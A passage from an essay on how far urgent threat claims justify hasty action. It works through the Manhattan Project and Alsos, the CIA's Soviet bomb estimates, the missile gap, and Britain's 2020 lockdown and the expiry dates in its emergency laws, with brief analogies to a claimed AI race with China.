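Historians disagree about what the Germans had been doing until then. Walker (1990) calls it a nuclear weapons programme run by scientists who knew what they were doing, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*. Elsewhere Walker describes the American and German projects as comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb programme, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function. Both sides agree that Germany never made the industrial effort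 a bomb required.

Popp and colleagues also conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. It might just have built a few bombs by 1944 from plutonium, an element that reactors produce from ordinary uranium, if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940. A German bomb was therefore unlikely but a real possibility when Frisch and Peierls wrote. Two years later the danger had almost gone, though nobody on the Allied side could be sure of that.

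### What the Alsos mission found

In 1943 the American government gave General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, control of all intelligence about foreign atomic work. Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. According to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists in Italy told the team that a German bomb would take at least a decade. In Paris the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress, but many of the interrogators did not fully trust him.

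Better evidence came from Strasbourg in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, read captured papers that included correspondence with Heisenberg. According to HistoryNet, he concluded that the Germans did not have a bomb and would not get one soon. They had not begun to separate uranium-235. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit later stressed that his finding came eight months before the first American test.

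Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, finds that Groves's organisation convinced America's scientific, military and political leaders that there would be no German bomb, although they had long believed that German science was ahead. Even so, the project hardly changed. At Hanford, in Washington state, two more plutonium reactors started up in December 1944 and February 1945, and a huge new uranium plant at Oak Ridge began work in January 1945. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 so much money and effort had gone into the project that stopping was out of the question.

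### Rotblat's departure and the new reasons

One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, did stop working on the bomb. He was a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, and he had joined only so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of people every day. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed for a time because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

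Security officers first produced a file accusing Rotblat of spying. Their chief admitted the file was worthless, but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Because of the order, he did not share his doubts with colleagues who might have agreed. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

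Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. In his view, the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The war with Japan became the main public justification, but this was a different argument, because there was no Japanese bomb to deter. American intelligence had never considered Japan a serious atomic threat, because it lacked the raw materials, the industry and enough physicists. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, says the goal gradually changed from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb even if Britain never meant to attack with it, and had warned that the civilian deaths might make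 it unsuitable for British use.

The time pressure in the new argument was also real, since people were dying every day the war went on. But someone who accepted the case for owning a bomb in 1940 could still reject the case for dropping one on a Japanese city in 1945.

### Two attempts to reopen the question

Scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago tried to start that second discussion. In June 1945 a committee of seven, including Szilard, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. Its chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of atomic weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of observers from many countries.

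Four senior physicists who advised the government considered a demonstration that same month. They reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They may have been right, since a failed demonstration could have encouraged Japan to fight on. But all four, including Oppenheimer, held leading positions in the project, so their review was not independent. The government's advisory committee kept to its earlier recommendation to use the bomb without warning.

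Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which he and 69 colleagues signed in July. They pointed out that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves's office held it until August 1. Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima on August 6.

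### The Soviet bomb

The Franck committee also guessed that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and warned that the United States could not prevent this by buying up uranium. American intelligence was less alarmed. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

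More analysis had made the forecasts worse, as Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows:

| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| August 24, 1949 | Unchanged, five days before the test |

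The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would need about as long to build a bomb as the United States had, and that it was short of uranium. They had evidence against the second assumption, because a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Calcium is used to extract uranium metal, and the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of it a year. With the calcium from Bitterfeld, Soviet factories could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that there was too little ore. They did not know about the deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

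Spying also helped the Soviet Union, saving it a year or two according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test. One of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, who had helped Peierls study German journals for signs of a bomb. The project that the Allies began out of fear of Germany thus helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

After the test, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly true of the earliest possible date, which was about ten months off, but the most probable date was off by almost four years. A forecaster who gives both kinds of date should say beforehand which one the forecast should be judged by.

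This was a missed alarm, partly because American leaders believed that they had years to spare. Houghton describes how they therefore saw no hurry to rebuild the intelligence organisation that had succeeded against Germany. Without it, they had little chance of finding out that they were wrong.

### Did a small chance of a Nazi bomb justify the project?

Defenders of the Manhattan Project can say that it was right to build the bomb whatever Alsos later found, because even a small chance of Hitler having the only one was intolerable. This is a strong argument for the decision to start. Suppose that losing the race would have been 50 times as bad as wasting the project's money and labour, and keep the other figures from the earlier example. Acting at once was then better if the chance of losing the race through delay was above about 0.4%. A reasonable person in 1940 could easily have put that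 chance higher.

The people who raised the alarm also had fairly little to gain. Szilard stood to receive research money, but he later campaigned against using the bomb, which suggests the fear was sincere. Losing a war to a nuclear-armed Germany would have been about as irreversible as a political loss can be.

By the end of 1944 the same calculation gave a different answer, because the chance of a German bomb had fallen almost to zero. The possible harm of continuing had also grown from mainly wasted money to include the deaths of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who had no say in the decision, and an arms race that nobody could call off afterwards. Continuing for a few more months was defensible, since the Strasbourg papers might have been incomplete. But by early May 1945 Alsos had captured Heisenberg and Germany had surrendered, three months before the first bomb fell on Japan.

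So the defence justifies starting the project but not everything done with it afterwards. An urgency claim needs fresh evidence each time someone uses it to justify another step, and so does the claim that Americans must hurry because of an alleged Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", which some of them make. Groves ran both the bomb project and the intelligence work on its German rival. He reported honestly that the rival was no longer competing, but nobody outside the project was responsible for asking whether the work should therefore change, and a sunset clause would at least have set a date for that question.

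## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s many American officers and politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and could then destroy American bombers before they could take off to retaliate. They called this expected Soviet lead the missile gap. American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, but this time most of them overestimated Soviet progress. Satellite photographs of the Soviet Union later showed that the United States was ahead.

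### The bomber gap

A false alarm about bombers preceded the missile gap. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the same ten Bison heavy bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some aircraft are always out of service, they assumed that the Soviet Union might own up to 40. It apparently had only the ten, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of these estimates.

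In July 1956 an American U-2 spy plane photographed about 30 Bison heavy bombers at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts assumed that every Soviet bomber base had as many and multiplied by the number of bases, but the other bases had no Bisons. By November 1957 the official forecast was more than 600 Soviet heavy bombers by the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of its other heavy bomber, the Bear, in service.

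Better analysis and more U-2 photographs brought the bomber estimates close to reality by 1958. The shortage of bombers did not reassure some experts, who took it as a sign that the Soviet Union was moving its effort from bombers to missiles. They were right about the shift, but the shortage gave them no basis for estimating how many missiles to expect.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. Analysts now expected up to ten between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

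The evidence consisted largely of four launches from a new test range, two of which had carried satellites. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the Joint Staff's intelligence officer objected that the other two had probably been satellite tests as well, so the missile's own test programme had not begun. The other agencies disagreed, and said the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs one year after it had its first ten, and 500 after two or three years.

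These two numbers stayed in use for a long time, although they were never forecasts. When the agencies repeated them in August 1958, they explained in a footnote that they had chosen both arbitrarily, to give some measure of what Soviet industry could produce. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* shows that the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. A reader who missed the footnote could easily conclude that the Soviet Union would soon have 500 missiles.

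Meanwhile, a panel of experts first led by Rowan Gaither had been studying how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. It reported to President Eisenhower on November 7, 1957, five weeks after Sputnik. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the secret report in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The panel's timetable didn't give numbers of missiles, but it warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs and that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, would be almost completely vulnerable. The danger would last until 1961 or 1962, when the United States could have warning radars and bombers ready to take off within minutes. The panel considered the next two years critical and the risk unacceptable if the country did not "act at once".

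The Gaither Report recommended that the United States plan for 600 ICBMs instead of 80 and 18 missile submarines instead of six, and build fallout shelters for the whole population. The full programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, when the annual defence budget was $38 billion.

Eisenhower told his advisers neither to panic nor to become complacent. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that spending too much on weapons and shelters could lose the country the economic and political struggle that was actually under way, and that building shelters only for Americans would lose it its European allies. Eisenhower had just been told to act at once, but he allowed five weeks to check the advice, giving the departments until December 15 to comment on the proposals, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National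 Security Council* (1957).

### The forecasts side by side

The government's main forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services wrote together. Any of them could record its disagreement in a footnote, so the declassified texts show who believed what. The table gives their figures for Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961, except for the majority's last figure, which is for September.

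| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | towards the low end of 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | no more than a few |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | accepted 10–25 |

The first row comes from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) and the second from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June figures come from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Historians now put the true number at about four.

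Forecasts for later years were further apart. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 launchers by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. In September 1961 the majority expected 75 to 125 by the same date.

Analysts based the early figures on assumptions rather than on counts of missiles. In February 1960 they worked out how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases, and assumed that its leaders would want about that many. By August they had found that the answer was too sensitive to small changes in the assumptions to be a reliable guide. They then relied partly on general arguments about Soviet strategy and on what the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* calls their "sense of the tempo" of the programme. In an annex on method, the CIA (1961) conceded that the trends were "at best only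 dimly seen".

The analysts had good evidence that the missile worked. By 1960 they had counted 25 long-range test firings, and the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* describes an orderly programme rather than a crash one. But successful tests do not show how many missiles a country will deploy. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller model. The forecasters had been roughly right about Soviet capabilities but had misjudged how the Soviet Union would choose to use them. Present estimates of China's lag in AI have to allow for a similar difference between building a system and using it widely.

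### Who gained from which number

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers and had the most to gain from them, because it would operate the American ICBMs. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates. According to the military writer John D. Gresham, the head of Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, roughly ten times as many as the country eventually built.

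However, budgets do not fully explain the estimates. A large Soviet missile force would also have been a good argument for the Navy's submarines, which are hard to find, and for the Army's anti-aircraft and anti-missile weapons. The Gaither panel recommended more of both. The State Department and the CIA bought no missiles, yet State's June 1961 estimate of 75 to 125 was above the majority's, and the CIA's was still wrong by a factor of more than ten.

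The Army also had a good argument. In August 1960 the agencies could not identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. Most of them called the direct evidence insufficient and relied on indirect evidence. The Army's intelligence chief replied that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". This was the best reasoning in the document, and anyone who dismissed it as a move in a budget fight would have missed it.

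The Gaither panel had a chemical company executive among its leaders, but also an MIT professor and the president of the Brookings Institution, a research institute. Its weakness was that some of its evidence came from Strategic Air Command itself, which supplied secret figures on how few of its bombers could have taken off in time on a recent day. John McCloy, a panel adviser, told Eisenhower that he had to take other people's word for this vulnerability. The figures were probably sound, since a military command is reluctant to admit that its bombers could not take off, but fixing the problem would bring Strategic Air Command more money.

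Politicians also had a stake in the dispute. Senator John F. Kennedy was speaking of a "missile gap" by August 1958, and he used it in his 1960 presidential campaign to accuse the Republicans of being weak on defence. He probably did not know that the gap was false. Critics have since accused him of knowing, because the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed him in July 1960, but on August 1 Dulles endorsed a forecast of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, so he can hardly have told Kennedy that there was nothing to fear. Eisenhower was right to deny the gap, but he had as clear an interest in the matter as Kennedy did, since he wanted to limit spending and see his own party win.

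The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained from American fear. In 1958 his government claimed that ICBMs were in mass production, and he later boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Khrushchev and the most worried American officers agreed about Soviet strength, but their agreement was weak evidence because both had reasons to exaggerate.

### What the cameras could settle

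The U-2 could photograph only the places it flew over, and Eisenhower allowed few flights because each one violated Soviet airspace. When the photographs showed no missile bases, Air Force officers could answer that the missiles were somewhere else in an enormous country. The flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2.

That August a Corona satellite returned its first film from orbit. Satellites could cover far more ground, so failing to find missiles became much stronger evidence that there were few. Suppose the Soviet Union had 12 missile bases scattered at random over the likely areas. Cameras that covered a tenth of those areas would have had about a 28% chance of missing all 12 bases, while cameras that covered half would have had a chance of about 1 in 4,000.

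By September 1961 the agencies had good photographic coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely. They also knew what to look for, because the bases resembled launch sites at the test ranges. They found five confirmed or possible ICBM bases, and nothing at many other places they had suspected. According to Gresham, the estimate also drew on new information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

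The new evidence left some questions open. The analysts had not previously suspected two of the five places, so there could be others. Photographs also could not show what Soviet leaders planned to build next, and the Air Force still expected 250 launchers by mid-1963. The evidence did confirm the alarming estimate that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Most of these were within reach of Western Europe, so the Soviet missile threat was real, but mainly to America's allies.

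This answer came nearly four years after the Gaither Report, when the period of greatest danger in the panel's timetable was almost over. If the forecast had been right and the United States had waited for proof, the proof would have come too late.

Secrecy prolonged the public argument. Eisenhower would not reveal what the U-2 had photographed to rebut the claims of a gap, although the Soviet government had known about the flights since the first one in 1956. Voters in 1960 therefore had to choose between the president's word and his opponents'. In February 1961 Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States.

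### What the alarm bought

Eisenhower raised defence spending slightly but did not adopt the Gaither programme. Kennedy got more money for many of the strategic weapons the programme had recommended, even after the gap had disappeared, but failed to get large sums for fallout shelters. In 1967 President Johnson said of the years before satellite photography, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

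Some of the measures were easy to reverse. The Air Force could take bombers off alert at any time, and warning radars and better intelligence were useful whether or not there was a gap. Governments could dismantle the missiles, though they could not recover the money spent on them. The effect on the Soviet Union was harder to undo. In February 1960 American analysts had already pointed out that once the United States had more protected missile sites, the Soviet Union would need many more ICBMs to threaten them.

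By October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972). Nobody can say how many of them it built in response to the American programme, and American agencies had long believed that it wanted several hundred in any case. But in its foreword to the Gaither Report, the Joint Committee on Defense Production compared the fear of falling behind to a ratchet that drove both countries to ever larger arsenals. Taxpayers in both countries paid for these weapons and people everywhere lived with the risk that someone would use them, while the Air Force suffered no comparable harm for overestimating the Soviet force.

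### Would the Soviet Union have attacked?

The alarm also depended on what Soviet leaders would do with an advantage. In February 1960, American intelligence agencies named 1961 as the Soviet leaders' best opportunity. Even after a perfect surprise attack, Soviet leaders would have had to expect retaliation from American bombers already in the air and from aircraft carriers and submarines at sea.

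*Windows of opportunity* (Lebow, 1984) asks whether states really attack when they hold a temporary military advantage. The United States held one in these years. The Gaither panel told Eisenhower that the country could already make a decisive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that its position might never be so strong again. The panel concluded that this could be the best time to negotiate. Eisenhower did not attack, and neither did Kennedy after he learned in 1961 that the American lead was larger than most analysts had thought.

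This example shows restraint by only one country. The Soviet Union never had the advantage, so its restraint was not tested in the same way. Khrushchev did exploit fear of his missiles, but he did so to intimidate other countries and gain prestige, and he began before any of the missiles were ready to fire. A forecast that a rival will soon be stronger therefore needs separate evidence about what the rival would do with its strength.

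### The case for the alarm

The people who raised the alarm in 1957 had good reasons. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the United States had a working one, and had put a half-tonne satellite into orbit. It was a police state that let foreigners see almost nothing of its armed forces. Analysts who remembered the Soviet atomic bomb also had reason to distrust low estimates of Soviet capabilities. American bombers really were vulnerable to attack by missiles or by other bombers.

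That is enough to justify putting bombers on alert, dispersing them and building radars. These steps were mostly reversible, so by the earlier calculation they required little more than a 2% chance of a dangerous Soviet lead, and in 1957 a reasonable person could have put the chance much higher. Another 520 ICBMs and a national shelter programme needed stronger evidence, because they cost far more and the missiles could provoke a response that the United States could not reverse.

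The defence also gets weaker each year. The agencies expected the first ten operational missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, then sometime in 1959, then by January 1960. In August 1960 they still could not find a base for them. Honest uncertainty can explain the forecasts made just after Sputnik, but by 1960 the analysts should have given more weight to three years of finding nothing.

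## Britain's 2020 lockdown and emergency laws with expiry dates

The missile gap was a false alarm, but in March 2020 Britain really did have little time to act. Covid-19 was spreading faster than the government's scientific advisers realised, and every day of delay left more infections to bring under control. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that the government should have ordered people to stay at home a week earlier than it did. Parliament also responded to the emergency by passing the Coronavirus Act 2020 in a few days, with an expiry date.

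### March 2020 by date

The government took most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on January 22. How long ministers could safely wait depended on the doubling time, the number of days it took infections to double.

| Date | What the advisers thought | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| March 13 | There were several times more cases than they had estimated | Asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week |
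| March 16 | More social distancing should start as soon as possible | Advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and whole households to isolate if one member fell ill |
| March 18 | Cases were doubling every 5 to 7 days, and Britain was 2 to 4 weeks behind Italy | Announced that schools would close |
| March 20 | Intensive care cases were doubling every 3 to 5 days | Ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to close |
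| March 23 | Intensive care cases were doubling every 3 to 4 days | Ordered people to stay at home |

On March 20, SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, thought London would very likely run out of intensive care beds by the end of the month even if the government acted that day, because new measures would take two to three weeks to reduce admissions (*Consensus view on Covid-19*, 2020). On March 23, SAGE expected that London could exceed its intensive care capacity within ten days (*SAGE 18 minutes*, 2020). Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the lockdown that evening.

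Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, later told a parliamentary committee that the modellers had seen the doubling time fall to three days in mid-March. But SAGE was still assuming 5 to 7 days on March 18, so the change probably came slightly later than he remembered.

SAGE had considered triggers only a short time in advance. On March 5 it gave a team at Imperial College London until the next day to compare triggers and timings for restrictions, as *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) records. The government never committed to a trigger, so when the estimate changed, ministers still had to decide how to respond.

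### What a week's delay does

If infections double every d days, then after t days there are 2^(t/d) times as many. Suppose that 1,000 people a day are catching the virus, and nobody does anything for a week:

| Doubling time | New infections per day after a week |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 2,000 |
| 5 days | 2,600 |
| 4 days | 3,400 |
| 3 days | 5,000 |

If infections fall at the same speed after a lockdown starts, whenever that is, a delay multiplies all later infections by the same factor. On SAGE's estimate of March 18, a week's delay would roughly double them or a little more. On its estimate of March 23, a week's delay would multiply them by about three to five.

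The government had even less time to protect London's hospitals than these figures suggest. On March 17 London had 62 Covid patients in intensive care. With a doubling time of 5 to 7 days it would have about 250 to 430 two weeks later, and with a doubling time of 3 to 4 days about 700 to 1,600. Restrictions take two to three weeks to reduce admissions, so the government could have done little on March 17 to change the number at the end of the month.

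Delay also makes a lockdown longer. If infections double every 3 to 4 days before lockdown and halve every two weeks under it, each week of delay adds about three and a half to five weeks to the time needed to bring infections down to a given level. People who hated the restrictions therefore had a good reason to want them early if they were going to be imposed at all.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

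The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response of Britain's governments as "too little, too late". It estimates that locking down a week earlier would have prevented approximately 23,000 deaths in England up to July 1, 2020, or about 48% of deaths in the first wave.

These figures come from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They fitted the model to data from the English regions, then simulated the epidemic with restrictions starting a week earlier. Their central estimate was 25,600 deaths instead of 48,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. Acting a week earlier might therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

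In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised how the inquiry had presented this estimate. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19* objected to the claim in the inquiry's executive summary that modelling had "established" the number, which a model cannot do. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial professor who gave the inquiry this evidence, that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. The inquiry had attributed the whole reduction in deaths to a compulsory lockdown on March 16, but in the model the advice to avoid contact would already have gone out on about March 9.

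In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that the wording was too definite. But he stood by the conclusion about timing, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports stronger objections from two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued that nobody can test the model's assumptions, and that the law's effect is hard to isolate because many people were already travelling less and seeing fewer people before March 23. They also complained that the modelling was not peer-reviewed, but Knock and colleagues had published theirs in a peer-reviewed journal in 2021.

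Heneghan and Jefferson are right that the model cannot separate the effects of compulsion from those of voluntary caution. This weakens the case for an earlier legal order more than the case for earlier action. If people were willing to change their behaviour without a law, the government could have asked them to sooner. The inquiry itself thinks that earlier advice might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

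By March 23 the milder option was probably no longer available. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its *Module 2 Report* that a lockdown had become unavoidable, but that the governments' "own acts and omissions" had made it so. A measure can be necessary even when the people calling for it helped create the need for it.

The governments had a similar choice that autumn. The inquiry found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown that began on November 5. The Welsh government received advice on October 5 that it needed further restrictions, but waited until October 23 to impose a two-week lockdown.

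### Why people could check this claim quickly

By 2020 epidemiologists had known for a century how infections grow when most people have no immunity. American analysts in 1957, by contrast, had to guess what the Soviet Union was building and what its leaders intended. The main unknown in 2020 was how fast infections were growing, and a few days of data could narrow it down. If 100 patients become 200 in six days, the doubling time is six days, and if they become 400, it is three.

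Several university teams, including groups at Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, worked on the same question with different models. The government published counts of cases and deaths every day, so outsiders could do their own calculations. Northern Italy showed what would happen to hospitals if cases kept growing.

The data had serious faults. Britain tested so few people that confirmed cases were a poor measure of infections. Intensive care admissions were more reliable but reflected infections from a couple of weeks earlier. These faults mostly made the epidemic look smaller than it was, so they were poor reasons to wait.

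The scientists also had little to gain from raising the alarm. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) reports that the governments' advisers were usually unpaid and that some suffered abuse and threats. Ferguson has a reputation to defend in the later argument about the 23,000 deaths, because his team produced that estimate, but that doesn't affect the hospital figures of March 2020.

So the threat was verifiable, the people making the claim had little stake in it, and waiting would cause deaths, an irreversible harm. The value of p in the earlier rule for weighing delay against a rushed mistake was close to one.

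### Who paid for the lockdown

Many people would have suffered if the alarm had proved false. Britain's economic output fell by about a fifth in April 2020. The state spent about £70 billion paying much of the wages for 11.7 million jobs at one time or another. Most children missed months of school. Some ill people stayed away from hospitals because the government had told them to stay at home, and bereaved families could not hold normal funerals.

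The lockdown harmed some groups more than others. Older people were at the greatest risk from the virus, while children and young workers in shops and restaurants gave up a great deal for much less benefit. Disabled and poorer people often suffered from both the disease and the restrictions, and the inquiry found that governments had not properly considered the harm to them. Few of the people who advised or decided on the lockdown risked their own incomes.

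Critics have accused the inquiry of neglecting this side too. In Collateral Global's *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, a group of academics complained that the inquiry had grown out of petitions by bereaved families and gave little opportunity to people the policies had harmed.

Some of the harm would have happened without a lockdown, since frightened people avoid restaurants. Governments could also recover some of the money over time, and children could make up some of their schooling. These harms are a strong argument for acting early with milder measures and ending restrictions as soon as possible, but they do little to justify the delay in March, which led to a lockdown anyway.

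Ending the restrictions took far longer than Johnson had suggested. On March 19 he said the country could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks. Hallett notes that the final legal restrictions in England ended 101 weeks after he said it.

### How the Coronavirus Act got its expiry date

After a 2016 exercise simulating a flu pandemic, officials drafted an emergency bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. But the government never published the draft, as the Law Gazette reported, so Parliament had no chance to examine it while there was time.

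Britain also had a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations at once. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days unless ministers renew them. On March 2 ministers decided against using the Act. It covers only urgent cases, and officials thought they had about eight weeks before the epidemic peaked, which was enough time to pass a new law. A briefing for Johnson added that using such extreme powers "would undoubtedly signal lack of grip".

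Three weeks later, the government had very little time. It introduced the Coronavirus Bill on March 19, members of Parliament (MPs) first debated it on March 23, and it became law on March 25 after three sitting days. Officials had been measuring the time until the peak, but the country needed restrictions well before then to keep the peak low.

Most of the Act's powers were to expire after two years, but some MPs wanted an earlier date. As a compromise, the government agreed that the House of Commons would vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers (Fowler, 2021, *Coronavirus Act renewal*). Ministers also had to report every two months on which powers were in force.

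On the first day of debate, the Conservative MP David Davis warned that the review would become "a rubber stamp" if MPs could not remove individual powers (quoted in CVRO, 2021, a briefing from a University of Birmingham group that tracked these reviews). His warning proved largely correct. MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and again that October. They could debate the motion for at most 90 minutes, and the Speaker selected no amendments. In March 2021 they had to debate it together with three other Covid items, three days after the government published its report on the Act's first year.

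One of the powers MPs renewed let the police detain people who might be infectious. The Crown Prosecution Service had reviewed the charges brought under it during the first months and found that all were wrong, usually because nobody had shown that the accused might be infectious. MPs who objected to this power could vote against it only by voting against all the others, including those that helped hospitals find staff.

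### What lapsed and when

No vote ended any power under the Act, but many powers ended early. The table is based on the Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022).

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Changes to mental health law in England, which would have let one doctor instead of two approve a detention |
| July 2021 | Twelve provisions, including one that relaxed councils' duties to provide social care |
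| December 2021 | Seven provisions and parts of an eighth |
| March 24, 2022 | Most of the remaining temporary provisions, on the planned date |
| By September 2022 | Five provisions that the government had extended for up to six months |

Fowler thinks the votes helped indirectly. Before each one, ministers offered to give up powers they did not need, so that MPs would agree to renew the rest. The regular reports made it harder to keep unused powers.

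Parliament kept four of the five extended provisions by putting them in other laws. One let coroners hold inquests into Covid deaths without a jury, and Parliament extended it for at least two more years. The other three let people attend or watch court hearings remotely, and these became permanent. By June 2022 courts were holding about 7,000 remote hearings a week, so there was a good case for keeping them. Because the provisions were due to expire, the government had to make that case in an ordinary bill.

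The larger problem was that the Coronavirus Act's expiry date did not apply to the main lockdown powers. The orders that kept people in England at home were made under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date, so MPs could have repealed the whole Coronavirus Act without ending a lockdown. The rules on masks, self-isolation and hotel quarantine also came under the 1984 Act. By October 2021 ministers had laid 513 sets of Covid regulations before Parliament, and only 26 of them (5%) used the Coronavirus Act.

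Under the 1984 Act, ministers could bring urgent regulations into force immediately and ask Parliament to approve them within 28 days. They had used this procedure 118 times by March 2022, sometimes with little reason for urgency. The government made self-isolation compulsory this way in September 2020, after months of public discussion. It advised people to wear face coverings in May 2020 and brought in the legal requirements over the following three months, so there was time for a debate first.

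The haste caused mistakes that a little checking might have prevented. Ministers amended one set of English travel regulations 57 times, and prosecutors found that people had been charged under versions that no longer existed. Police leaders once received a new law 16 minutes before it took effect. Hallett recommends that urgent regulations normally expire within two months, which would have put the expiry dates on the powers that mattered most.

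### The USA PATRIOT Act

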